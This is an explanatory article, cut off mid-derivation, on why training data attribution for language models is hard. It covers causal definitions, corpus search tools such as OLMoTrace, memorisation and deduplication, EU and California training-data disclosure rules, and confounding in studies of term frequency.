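# Why the causes of a language model's output are hard to establish when its training corpus is web-scale

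## What a causal explanation of a model's output would have to show

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary. To continue the text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. If the text is "Marie Curie was born in", a good model will very likely continue with "Warsaw".

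The model acquired that answer from its training corpus, the collection of documents from which it learned to predict text. Most such corpora come largely from the web and are too large for anyone to read. *Training data attribution* is the attempt to assign training documents a share of responsibility for a model's behaviour. This is difficult because documents are only one of several things that shape an output, and a document can state the answer without having affected the model.

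### How an output comes about

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts the next token of corpus text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (millions or billions of numbers) to make the true next token more probable. Post-training is all later training, such as fine-tuning on chosen answers and reinforcement learning from a reward signal.

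The line between pretraining and post-training is not always sharp. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the training data along with the models. The models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and then trained on long texts for another 50 or 100 billion tokens. The paper uses "post-training" only for the steps after these: fine-tuning on example answers, tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. Curie's birthplace could have entered at almost any of these stages. The 100-billion-token stage alone includes about 14 billion tokens of synthetic question-and-answer text.

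Training on the same corpus with a different seed also produces a different model. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, including the initial weights and the order of the data.

Three more things affect the output at answer time: the prompt, any retrieved text, and the random draw that picks each token. Retrieved text consists of documents that a search system fetches and places in the model's input. If it includes an encyclopedia article on Curie, the model may copy "Warsaw" from it. *The Randomness Floor* (2026) points out that each sampled token becomes context for the next, so two runs with the same model and settings but different sampling seeds produce different texts.

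Put together:

> output = f(weights(data, recipe, seed), prompt, retrieved text, sampling noise)

Here "data" means everything used in pretraining and post-training, and "recipe" means choices such as the network's design, the learning rate and the sequence of training stages. Everything inside the brackets is a candidate cause. An intervention changes one candidate while holding the others fixed, to see what effect the change has.

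The candidate causes interact, so nobody can attribute 60% of an output to the data and 40% to the prompt. If the prompt also tells the model to answer in French, the same weights will probably produce "Varsovie". That instruction would have little effect without the French documents in the corpus, which matter to this answer only because of the prompt.

### C4, the Pile and their successors

Two corpora come up again and again in research on this subject, because both are public and many well-known models learned from them.

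Google researchers built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, in 2019 from that April's text of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) describes the crude filters they used. They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and dropped pages with fewer than five sentences. They also dropped every page that contained a curly bracket, since curly brackets usually indicate computer code, which also excluded ordinary prose with a stray bracket. About 750 GB of English text remained. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) later examined the corpus, counting the text from each web address as one document. It found that Google's patent search site supplied the most text, some of it machine-translated. Wikipedia and newspapers also ranked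 high.

The Pile, built by the open research group EleutherAI, has a more deliberate make-up. It combines 22 sources into 825 GiB of text (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021, *The Pile*). Filtered Common Crawl pages make up 18% of the final mixture, biomedical papers from PubMed Central 14%, and a collection of books 12%. Code, court opinions, patents, film subtitles and the Enron company's emails make up smaller shares. The builders repeated the sources they thought better, so English Wikipedia, for instance, appears three times in each pass over the dataset.

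*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measures both corpora with the same tools, so the counts can be compared fairly. The table also shows the mixture that Ettinger and colleagues used to pretrain Olmo 3.

| Corpus | Year | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2019 | 365 million | 154 billion |
| The Pile | 2021 | 211 million | 286 billion |
| Dolma 3 Mix (for Olmo 3) | 2025 | 3.87 billion | 5.93 trillion |

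Token counts depend on the tokenizer. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an earlier corpus for the Olmo models, gives 175 billion for C4 and 387 billion for the Pile. But corpora have since grown by far more than such differences in counting. *Motif 3* (2026) reports pretraining on about 12.5 trillion tokens, some eighty times the size of C4, and its developers adjusted the mixture of sources continuously during the run. They also state that their list of public sources does not cover all the data, so an outsider could not rebuild the corpus even with unlimited computing power.

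A person reading one document a minute, day and night, would need almost 700 years to read C4 and more than 7,000 to read the Olmo 3 mixture. Any claim about which documents influenced an output therefore has to rest on a method other than reading the whole corpus.

### Resemblance, association and counterfactual

Suppose someone finds the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" in a biography in the corpus. Three claims about this sentence are easy to confuse.

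The weakest claim is that a document resembles the output. A text search can establish this, but the resemblance would exist even if the developers had left the document out of training.

A stronger claim is that the document's presence is associated with the output. Perhaps models whose corpora include the biography answer "Warsaw" more often than models whose corpora lack it. Dodge and colleagues found an association of this kind. A question-answering model favoured the word "Jewish" over "Arab" when asked who had done something good, and emotionally charged words in C4 were positive more often in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" (73.2%) than in those mentioning "Arab" (65.7%). They presented this as evidence that C4 could be the source of the bias, and an association alone can support little more than that. It may be due to a confounder, something that affects both the supposed cause and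 the outcome, so that they vary together even if neither causes the other. For example, a corpus with one good biography of Curie probably has many other pages about her, which could also lead a model to answer "Warsaw".

The causal claim is a counterfactual about what the model would have output if one factor had been different, in this case if the corpus had not contained the biography. Observation alone rarely settles this. The direct test is to intervene by changing the documents, training the model again, and comparing the outputs.

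*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure of this sort for pretraining data, with an example close to the Curie one. Suppose a model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France because it was trained on documents in which "Paris" and "France" occur together. Editing those documents so that the words no longer occur together, and repeating that stretch of training, should then make the answer less likely. Following the general literature on causality, the paper defines a causal effect as a measurable change in behaviour after a controlled change to the data. Under this definition, a factor can be a cause even if there are other causes and the behaviour persists without it. The paper's results show that the properties edited were not the sole causes of the behaviours studied.

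### The effect as a difference between averages

To make the causal claim precise, let *y* be some number that measures the output, such as the probability that the model gives to "Warsaw" after the prompt. (Using the probability in place of the sampled word takes the sampling noise out of the comparison.) Let *a* be a change to the training data. The treatment effect of *a* is

> E[*y*(*a*)] − E[*y*(no change)]

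where *y*(*a*) is the value of *y* for a model trained with the change, and E stands for the average over the randomness of training. One would train many models on the altered corpus and many on the original, each with its own seed, and subtract one average from the other. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, define influence in the same way, as an expected difference between a counterfactual model and the actual one.

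An example with invented numbers shows why the averaging matters. The change *a* removes the Curie biography, and the entries are the probabilities of "Warsaw" in five pairs of training runs.

| Seed | Original corpus | Biography removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.91 | +0.01 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.90 | +0.02 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.93 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.87 | −0.03 |
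| Average | 0.91 | 0.90 | −0.01 |

The estimated effect is −0.01. The minus sign means that "Warsaw" became less probable without the biography, so the biography made it more likely. But a researcher who ran only seed 2 would report an effect four times as large, and one who ran only seed 3 would conclude that the biography made "Warsaw" *less* likely. Even with all five pairs, the standard error is about 0.011, roughly as large as the estimate, so five pairs would not show that the biography had any effect.

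The choice of training seed can matter a good deal. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) compares nine small models (160 million parameters each) from training runs that varied the seed, the order of the data or the initial weights. At the low point of a dip during training, their accuracy on one test ranged from 14.7% to 36.3%. Yet replacing the second occurrence of a repeated name in the prompts with a different name shifted the gap between the models' scores for the candidate answers in the same direction in all nine runs. An edit to the prompt can therefore shift models' scores in a consistent direction even when their accuracy before the edit varies widely.

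Random variation between training runs is also less of a problem in larger models. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) compares models from different random runs with each other and with the frequencies at which tokens follow one another in the corpus. At 70 million parameters, the runs differed more from each other, on average, than from the corpus frequencies. For the two larger models, they differed less from each other than from the corpus frequencies. This is encouraging for work on large models, but it concerns average behaviour, and the effect of one document among billions could still be far smaller than the remaining noise.

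An average over training runs can also hide an effect. A document might make half of the runs more confident in "Warsaw" and the other half less confident, leaving the mean unchanged. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) therefore proposes predicting how the whole distribution of outputs over training runs depends on the data, and identifies training examples that change the distribution sharply without necessarily changing its mean.

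The formula also doesn't match the question people usually have in mind. Someone who wants to know why a chatbot answered "Warsaw" is asking about one particular model. According to *MAGIC* (2025), attribution methods usually predict how a *new* model would behave on average after retraining, not how a specific trained model would have behaved on different data. *MAGIC* proposes a setting in which only the data weights can vary between runs, which makes the single-model question answerable in principle. *GUDA* (2026), a paper on image generators, acknowledges that it uses "counterfactual" more loosely, to mean a comparison of models trained with and without a group of examples, and does not claim that this is a counterfactual about an individual case in the strict causal sense. The average behavior of retrained models and the behavior of one specific model are both legitimate quantities to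 estimate, but a result about one does not automatically apply to the other.

### Removing, reweighting, replacing

The formula leaves *a* open, and "the effect of this document" has no definite value until someone fills it in.

Removal is the most familiar choice. A document's leave-one-out effect is the change in an output after retraining the model without that document. On web data this definition is ambiguous, because a page may occur in many copies and removing it can mean dropping one copy or all of them.

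Reweighting a document is a smaller change than removing it. In ordinary training, every document has weight 1. Reweighting gives the Curie biography a weight of 1 + ε, with ε very small, and measures how fast the output changes as ε moves away from zero. Removal corresponds to a weight of 0. If the output changed linearly with the weight, the slope near 1 would give the effect of removal without retraining, but the relationship is often nonlinear.

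Li and colleagues tested this on a problem small enough to solve exactly, a simple classifier of clothing images whose training has a single best solution. They computed the exact effects of removing each training example and of increasing its weight by various amounts, then ranked the examples by each effect. The rankings diverged as the change in weight varied. There was no approximation error, so the rankings disagreed because they were based on different changes to training. The choice of *y* also mattered. Ranking examples by their effect on the model's raw score for an answer gave a significantly different order from ranking them by their effect on the loss, the penalty that training minimises.

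One can also replace the document, or part of what it teaches. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared deletion, reweighting and rewriting on the same examples in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They took four open models of one to seven billion parameters and picked out the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples with the most extreme estimated influence on abstention, the habit of declining questions that have no reliable answer. Then they retrained with the examples deleted, with their weight doubled, or with the answers rewritten. Rewriting the answers into refusals made the models abstain more, and rewriting them the other way made them abstain less. Deletion and doubling had unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Each example counts for far more in fine-tuning than a web page does in pretraining, but in either case, finding that deletion has no effect doesn't establish what rewriting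 the same example would do. For instance, a model may still answer "Warsaw" when the Curie biography is replaced with a soup recipe, but that doesn't show what it would answer if the replacement were a biography that names Paris.

On a larger scale, developers replace part of the data mixture. Pretraining runs on a fixed budget of tokens, so more of one kind of text means less of another. To choose the Olmo 3 mixture, Ettinger and colleagues trained many proxy models (small stand-ins for the real one) of 30 million parameters, each on a different blend of sources and topics. They used the results to fit equations that predict performance on each task from the blend. The resulting mixture of web topics leaned heavily towards science and software. In a test with one-billion-parameter models, it improved predictions on 41 of 54 tasks compared with the natural proportions. This is sound interventional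 evidence about topics, but it doesn't show whether the model got "Warsaw" from a single biography.

### Sources that support and sources that contribute

Two research communities use the word "attribution" for different things, which causes much confusion. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separates the two meanings. A *corroborative* source supports the output by containing the same words, a paraphrase, or something that implies it. A *contributive* source is a training document that affected the model, as judged by comparison with a model trained without it.

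Whether a source supports a sentence does not depend on which model produced it. An article about Curie written last week supports the answer "Warsaw", but it cannot have contributed to a model that finished training last year. A document can also contribute to an output without supporting it. A page on Polish chemists that never mentions Curie's birthplace might strengthen the link between her name and Poland, and so make the model more likely to answer "Warsaw". Worledge and colleagues note that attribution methods flag some training documents whose content is irrelevant to the output. This looks like an error if one expects citations, but those documents may have influenced the output.

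Worledge and colleagues also distinguish two ways of measuring contribution. Most existing work measures the change in loss, so any shift in the probability of the answer counts. They suggest comparing the answers themselves. If removing a document changes the answer from "Warsaw" to "Poland", the document contributed, because "Poland" does not imply "Warsaw". If the answer changes to "Warsaw, in Poland", the document did not contribute, because the new answer still implies the old one. By this test, the biography in the invented table contributed nothing, because the model gives "Warsaw" a probability of about 0.9 with or without it.

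### Who needs a causal answer

For many purposes, it is enough to find a reliable source that supports the output. A reader who wants to check whether Curie was born in Warsaw can use a good encyclopedia and doesn't need to know how the model's weights were trained.

Worledge and colleagues observe that checking an answer against outside sources can expose a mistake but offers developers little help in correcting the model. If a model gives Paris as Curie's birthplace, its developers need to know which change to the training data would alter the answer in the next version. They therefore need to estimate the treatment effect of a change they can carry out, averaged over random seeds that have not yet been drawn.

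An auditor checking whether a model has memorised someone's medical record needs to know about that particular model, and an average over hypothetical retrained models is only indirect evidence about it. For such cases, Worledge and colleagues suggest requiring that a training document both match the output exactly and have had a large influence on it.

Rights holders may have the hardest demand to meet. A scheme that pays authors for their contribution has to find all the documents that mattered and give the same result when someone repeats the calculation. Paying for resemblance to the output would reward pages that changed nothing. Paying by leave-one-out effect could leave every author unpaid when hundreds of pages state the same fact, such as Curie's birthplace, because removing any one of them may not change the answer.

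## Searching the training corpus for the source of an output

A novelist who suspects that a model learned from her books will first want to know whether the training corpus contains them. If the developers have published the corpus and somebody has indexed it, she can search trillions of tokens for one of her sentences in under a second. A match shows that the sentence is in the corpus, but not that the model would have written anything different without it.

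### Finding a phrase among trillions of tokens

Scanning terabytes of text for every query would be far too slow, so exact search relies on an index that a program builds once, in advance. The usual choice is a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, used one to look for repeated passages in web text. They illustrate it with the word "banana", which has six suffixes, one starting at each letter:

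| Suffix, in alphabetical order | Starting position |
|---|---|
| a | 6 |
| ana | 4 |
| anana | 2 |
| banana | 1 |
| na | 5 |
| nana | 3 |

The array holds only the positions (6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3), because a program can look up the text at any position. The suffixes that begin with "ana" are next to each other in the list, in the second and third rows, so "ana" occurs twice, at positions 4 and 2.

The program finds the right block in a long list by repeatedly comparing the phrase with the middle entry and discarding the half that cannot contain it. Doubling the corpus adds only one step. For 4.6 trillion tokens, the program needs about 43 steps to find the start of the block and another 43 to find its end. The distance between the two is the number of occurrences.

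*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) applied this technique at the scale of language-model training, with indexes covering 5 trillion tokens. It sorts tokens, whereas the banana example sorts letters. The index takes up about seven bytes per token, more than the text itself, but it can stay on disk, and counting a phrase of any length still takes only a fraction of a second.

The search finds only exact matches, though. A search for "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" will miss "Curie, a native of Warsaw", and it can miss a page that contains the full sentence if a stray line break interrupts it.

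### Tracing a whole answer

Infini-gram users have to supply a phrase to look up, but a person reading a model's answer doesn't know which of its phrases to try. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches for all of them. It covers the complete training data of one of the institute's Olmo 2 models, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data. It works in four steps.

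1. Starting from each token of the answer, the program finds the longest run of text that also occurs verbatim somewhere in the corpus. One lookup per starting point is enough, because the longest match always lies next to the place in the sorted list where the answer's own text would go. The program drops runs that lie inside longer ones, that break off in the middle of a word, or that continue past the end of a sentence.
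2. Most of these runs are stock phrases such as "was one of the first". To find the distinctive ones, the program multiplies together the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each run and keeps the runs with the lowest products. This favours long runs and rare words. The number it keeps is 5% of the answer's length in tokens.
3. For each remaining run, it fetches up to ten documents that contain it.
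4. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search method that scores them by the words they share with a query (here the prompt and the answer together), and shows them beside the highlighted text.

Searching the training corpus this way takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. It is a good way to check a fact or to discover that a line of verse that seems original was written by someone else.

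OLMoTrace does not use the model to find matching documents. It would return the same documents for "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" whether a model or a person wrote the sentence, so its results cannot identify what caused a model to write it. The tool's developers warn users not to interpret the documents as causes of the output. The tool also shows at most ten documents. If, hypothetically, 800 pages contained the sentence, the user would see ten of them and have no more reason to think the model learned the fact from those ten than from the other 790.

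### Searching by meaning

A search system can find passages that make the same point in different words by comparing meanings. A neural network turns each passage of the corpus into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The system does the same with the output and returns the passages whose lists are closest to the output's. It should now find "Curie, a native of Warsaw" and a French page about her birth in "Varsovie".

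The results of an embedding search are harder to interpret than exact matches. An exact search finds nothing if the phrase isn't in the corpus, but an embedding search can always find a nearest passage, even when the corpus contains nothing relevant. The nearest passage also depends on the network that produced the embeddings, so two systems can return different passages from the same corpus.

The developers of Steerling, a language model designed to be interpretable, use similarity to link outputs to training text. Their 2026 paper states that the method does not estimate the effect of removing a document. Like OLMoTrace, the method therefore shows only that an output resembles training text, and the resemblance is looser than the kind OLMoTrace finds.

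### Why a match is not a cause

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Ken Ziyu Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's output depends on the matching text in its training data. They trained language models and collected training sequences that the models could complete word for word when given the beginning. Then they removed those sequences from the corpus and trained new models from scratch.

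When the filter removed only exact copies, the new models still completed about 40% of the sequences verbatim. A stricter filter, which also removed text that shared much shorter runs of tokens with the sequences, reduced this to about 1%.

An exact search of the original corpus would have found a perfect match for every sequence. In about 40% of cases, that match was unnecessary, because the output was the same without it. The other 60% are better evidence of causation, since the verbatim completion disappeared when the text was removed. But the filter removed all exact copies at once, so even these cases can't isolate the effect of a particular web page. The stricter filter removed far more text, so the fall to 1% shows that related passages mattered without showing which ones.

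A model can complete a passage that its developers have deleted from the training corpus. One reason is that near-duplicates of the passage can remain. Much web text comes from templates, and Lee and colleagues give the example of two travel pages in C4 that are identical except for details such as the airports, the months and the number of flights. Deleting one such page leaves the others made from the same template in the corpus.

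Near-duplicates are also hard to remove. To look for them, Lee and colleagues represented each document by the set of all its runs of five consecutive words. They measured the overlap between two documents with the Jaccard index *s*, the number of runs the documents share divided by the number of different runs in both together. Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so they used a method based on hashing, called MinHash, that flags a pair as a possible match with probability

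> 1 − (1 − *s*^20)^450

They then compared the flagged pairs more closely, and counted two documents as duplicates if editing less than a fifth of the text would turn one into the other. Small changes in the formula's input can greatly change its result. The next table applies the formula to an invented case, a 50-word text and a copy with a few widely separated words changed.

| Words changed | Overlap *s* | Chance that the method flags the pair |
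|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 99.7% |
| 2 | 0.64 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.06% |

With three words changed, the texts are still 94% identical and would easily pass the final comparison, but they almost never reach it. Lee and colleagues also searched for exact repeats of at least 50 tokens, which would also miss the pair because the changed words break the matching text into shorter pieces. A few changed words matter much less in longer documents.

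Retraining confirms that repetition increases memorisation. Lee and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on C4 before and after removing duplicates, and the models trained on the cleaned data emitted memorised text about ten times less often. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed that the same models memorised less, but found that the benefit was smaller for passages that had been very common in the original corpus, probably because some copies had escaped the filter.

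A second reason is that an output may share only short phrases with each of its sources. One page may contain "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and another "in Warsaw on 7 November 1867". A model that has learned both can produce "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw on 7 November 1867" even if no page contains that sentence.

Finally, when the output is predictable text, an exact match in the corpus may have contributed almost nothing to it. A model that has learned to count can continue a list of consecutive numbers whether or not it has seen that list, because it is using a general skill learned from a huge number of documents.

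### Influence without a shared phrase

A document can also influence an output without sharing any phrase with it. A French page that gives the birthplace of "Maria Skłodowska" as "Varsovie" shares no phrase with "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", yet it could strengthen the association that produces the English answer. OLMoTrace would not find this page. A search by meaning might find it, but could not show whether it had any effect on the output.

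A text can also influence a model indirectly, through another model that generated some of its training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company generated some of the model's training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Suppose that GPT-5.5 was trained on a biography of Curie and then wrote practice questions about famous chemists for GPT-6 Astra. The biography would have influenced GPT-6 Astra even if OpenAI had left it out of that model's corpus. Searching that corpus would not reveal the influence, even with a complete index.

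Documents missing from a corpus can also affect a model's output. C4's builders dropped every page that contained a word from a list of obscene or offensive terms. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without this filter and got 30 million more documents. The filter had disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ+ people. If a model handles such text badly, the missing pages may be the cause, and a search of the finished corpus cannot find them.

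### What audits found in C4 and the Pile

Dodge and colleagues could make this comparison because they published the unfiltered text alongside the filtered version. Until 2021, C4 had been public mainly as a set of scripts that cost thousands of dollars to run. The researchers also put a searchable index of C4 online, a forerunner of the tools described above.

LAMA tests a model's knowledge of facts like Curie's birthplace by having it fill in a missing word in a sentence. In the two parts of LAMA that Dodge and colleagues checked, 4.6% and 5.7% of the sentences appeared verbatim in C4, so a model trained on C4 could answer those items by recalling the sentence. The overlap was larger for one collection of summaries, where almost 25% of the reference answers were in C4. These figures show that copying was possible, but whether a particular model copied an answer depends on what it would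 have answered if the text had not been in its training data.

The audit also provides some evidence about who wrote the corpus. About half of the sampled pages were hosted in the United States. India, despite its very large English-speaking population, hosted only 3.4% as many. Server location is a rough guide to where a page was written, since many sites use hosts abroad. More than a tenth of the patents may have been machine-translated.

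Lee and colleagues found that 3.04% of the documents in C4 were near-duplicates of others, and 7.18% of the tokens lay in exact repeats of at least 50 tokens, even though C4's builders had already tried to remove duplicates. A garbled 61-word sentence about wedding designs occurred 61,036 times. Most groups of near-duplicates consisted of two documents, but the largest had 250,933.

The Pile contained even more repetition, part of it deliberate. When EleutherAI removed near-duplicates to train a second set of models, the corpus shrank from about 300 billion tokens to 207 billion, as Biderman and colleagues reported in *Pythia* (2023). A document that looks like the source of an output is therefore often one of several, or several thousand, with nearly the same text.

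### Which models have open corpora

None of these searches is possible unless the developers publish the training data. Many companies release a model's weights, which lets others run the model but doesn't show them what it was trained on. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) notes that models that also have open data are much rarer. Its main example is Pythia, a family of 16 models that EleutherAI released in 2023 with their training data, code and snapshots saved during training. EleutherAI trained all the models on the data in the same order, which helps researchers change one thing and compare the results.

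More capable models with open data have followed, including Olmo 3 and the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) states that anyone can download all the training datasets, and the developers publish a list with exact versions and licences. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 16 billion parameters, released with its data mixtures, training code and snapshots from every major stage of training.

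The version of the corpus being searched matters because public data can disappear. Books3, the Pile's large collection of books, went offline in 2023 after a copyright complaint, so someone who downloads the public parts of the Pile today gets less than the early models were trained on. If a search of this smaller copy doesn't find a book, the book may still have been in the training data.

### What developers of closed models must disclose

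Developers of the leading commercial models do not make their training corpora public, so outsiders depend on what those developers choose or are required to disclose. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives the template for this summary, which covers every stage of training, from pretraining to post-training, but not text that a system retrieves when answering.

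For someone trying to trace an output, the required detail is thin:

- **Size.** Providers choose one of three ranges for text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. C4 and the Olmo 3 mixture, which is almost forty times larger, fall into the same range. Providers need not reveal the proportions of their sources.
- **Public datasets.** Providers must name a dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type. In a public collection the size of the Olmo 3 mixture, the threshold would be about 178 billion tokens, so even the whole of C4 could go unnamed.
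- **Crawled websites.** Providers must list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of text taken from them. Small companies can list fewer. The rule covers only pages that the provider collected itself or had others collect for it, and not those that arrived through a public archive such as Common Crawl.
- **Individual works.** Providers need not list them. The Commission merely recommends that they tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a given domain.

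The notice justifies these limits by the need to protect trade secrets.

In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports using more than 10 trillion tokens of text. It names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, and doesn't say which of the archive's many snapshots it used. In the field for domain names, it lists kinds of site, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". A reader can infer that the corpus very probably includes pages about Marie Curie, but not whether it includes a particular biography or how many copies it contains.

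Providers were slow to comply. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched in January 2026 and found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. They could assess five documents, all from other providers, and the one for Apertus scored highest.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

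More summaries have appeared since, but they remain vague. The AI Accountability Lab, a Dublin research group that includes Blankvoort and Pandit, reviewed 38 of them in August. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had listed the specific websites it crawled and that most had not said which version of Common Crawl they used. The group's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now includes 80 summaries and 46 models that appear to lack one.

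California has required a "high-level summary" of training data since January 2026. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, calls the early disclosures vague and argues that even a full account of the contents would leave out why developers chose them. For instance, outsiders don't know how the companies' crawlers decide which pages to collect, so it is harder to say what the corpus would have contained without a given page.

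xAI is challenging the California law in court, arguing that it forces the company to give away trade secrets. A federal appeals court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* Even if the law survives, it does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works, so the novelist would still be unable to look up her books.

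## Word counts in the corpus and the problem of confounding

An index that finds a phrase in a corpus can also count how often it appears. Researchers can use these counts to check, across thousands of facts, whether a model does better on those the corpus mentions more often. This doesn't require finding the page from which a model learned a particular fact, such as where Marie Curie was born. Models usually do better on the facts mentioned more often, but it is hard to show that the mentions are the reason.

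### Common numbers and correct sums

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) studied three models trained on the Pile. The largest, GPT-J, has 6 billion parameters. They counted how often each whole number of up to six digits appeared in the corpus, then gave the models questions such as "What is 24 times 18?", with the first number below 100 and the second between 1 and 50. Most prompts began with a few solved examples.

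GPT-J was over 20 percentage points more accurate when the first number was 24 than when it was 23, which is rarer in the Pile. Razeghi and colleagues ranked the first numbers by frequency and measured how much more accurate GPT-J was on the most common tenth than on the rarest tenth. With two solved examples in the prompt, it got 35.9% of multiplications right, with a gap of 77.6 points, and 88.2% of additions right, with a gap of 16.8 points. The gap for multiplication grew to 89.9 points when they ranked the questions by how often the first number appeared within five words of the correct answer.

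A model that had mastered multiplication should do about as well with 23 as with 24, especially since even the rare numbers in the study occur millions of times in the Pile. But small and round numbers are both common in text and easy to multiply, so a model might do better on them even if its corpus contained every number equally often. Razeghi and colleagues did not retrain a model on a corpus with altered word counts, and they state that they make no causal claim and may not have eliminated every confounder.

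### Trivia questions and the documents behind them

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) did a similar study of facts in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* and followed it with a retraining experiment. For a question such as "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. To find these documents, they used a program that recognises people, places and other entities, even under different names. Running it over 2.1 TB of text, including C4 and the Pile, took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

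Many of the documents counted as relevant were not. In a hand check of 300 documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something useful. Even so, the counts tracked accuracy closely. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when around ten documents were counted as relevant, and more than 55% when around 10,000 were.

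Questions about rare facts may simply be harder. Kandpal and colleagues found that people answering questions from one of their two datasets did best on the rare facts, but they had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. Their scores therefore measure how hard the answer is to find on a page, whereas the models had to answer from memory.

A more direct check on fame used counts of documents that mention only the person or only the answer. These counts also predicted accuracy across the whole dataset, but not among questions with fewer than five relevant documents. This suggests that fame doesn't help if the corpus rarely mentions the person and the answer together. But models did badly on nearly all of these questions, so there was little variation in accuracy to predict.

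For the retraining experiment, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4. They then took 100 questions from each band of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on), deleted every document relevant to any of them, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few.

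This is much better evidence of causation than a correlation, but the deletions removed about 30% of C4. The second model therefore trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues tried to allow for this by examining only the questions whose documents they had deleted, but a generally weaker model would do worse on those questions too. Training a third model on C4 with a random 30% removed would have shown how much of the fall came from losing the relevant documents.

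### How fame can exaggerate an effect

Famous people differ from obscure ones in several ways that could help a model answer questions about them. They appear more often in a corpus and in more contexts, such as timelines, quizzes and lists of prizewinners. Descriptions of them are also more consistent, because many pages repeat the same few biographies. A famous person's name is therefore likely to appear often with their birthplace. Fame may also improve the model's answers about that person for reasons other than this co-occurrence, in which case it confounds the relationship between co-occurrence and accuracy.

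An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. A model is asked where each of 1,000 people was born. Half of them are famous, and half have high co-occurrence, meaning that many documents mention both the person and the birthplace.

| Group | People | Accuracy | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous, high co-occurrence | 450 | 0.90 | 405 |
| Famous, low co-occurrence | 50 | 0.80 | 40 |
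| Obscure, high co-occurrence | 50 | 0.40 | 20 |
| Obscure, low co-occurrence | 450 | 0.30 | 135 |

The model is right about 425 of the 500 people with high co-occurrence (0.85) and 175 of the 500 with low co-occurrence (0.35), a gap of 0.50. But among famous people alone the gap is only 0.10, and it is the same among obscure people. The overall gap is larger because 90% of the people with high co-occurrence are famous, compared with 10% of those with low co-occurrence.

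The *backdoor formula*, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, corrects for this:

> P(*Y* | do(*X*)) = Σ_z P(*Y* | *X*, *z*) P(*z*)

Here *Y* is a correct answer, *X* is the level of co-occurrence, and *z* runs over the values of the confounder, famous and obscure. The expression do(*X*) means that someone sets *X* by intervention, as opposed to finding it at that level. The ordinary average, P(*Y* | *X*), weights each group by P(*z* | *X*), its share among people who have that level of co-occurrence. The formula instead weights it by P(*z*), its share in the whole population. In the example, both shares are one half:

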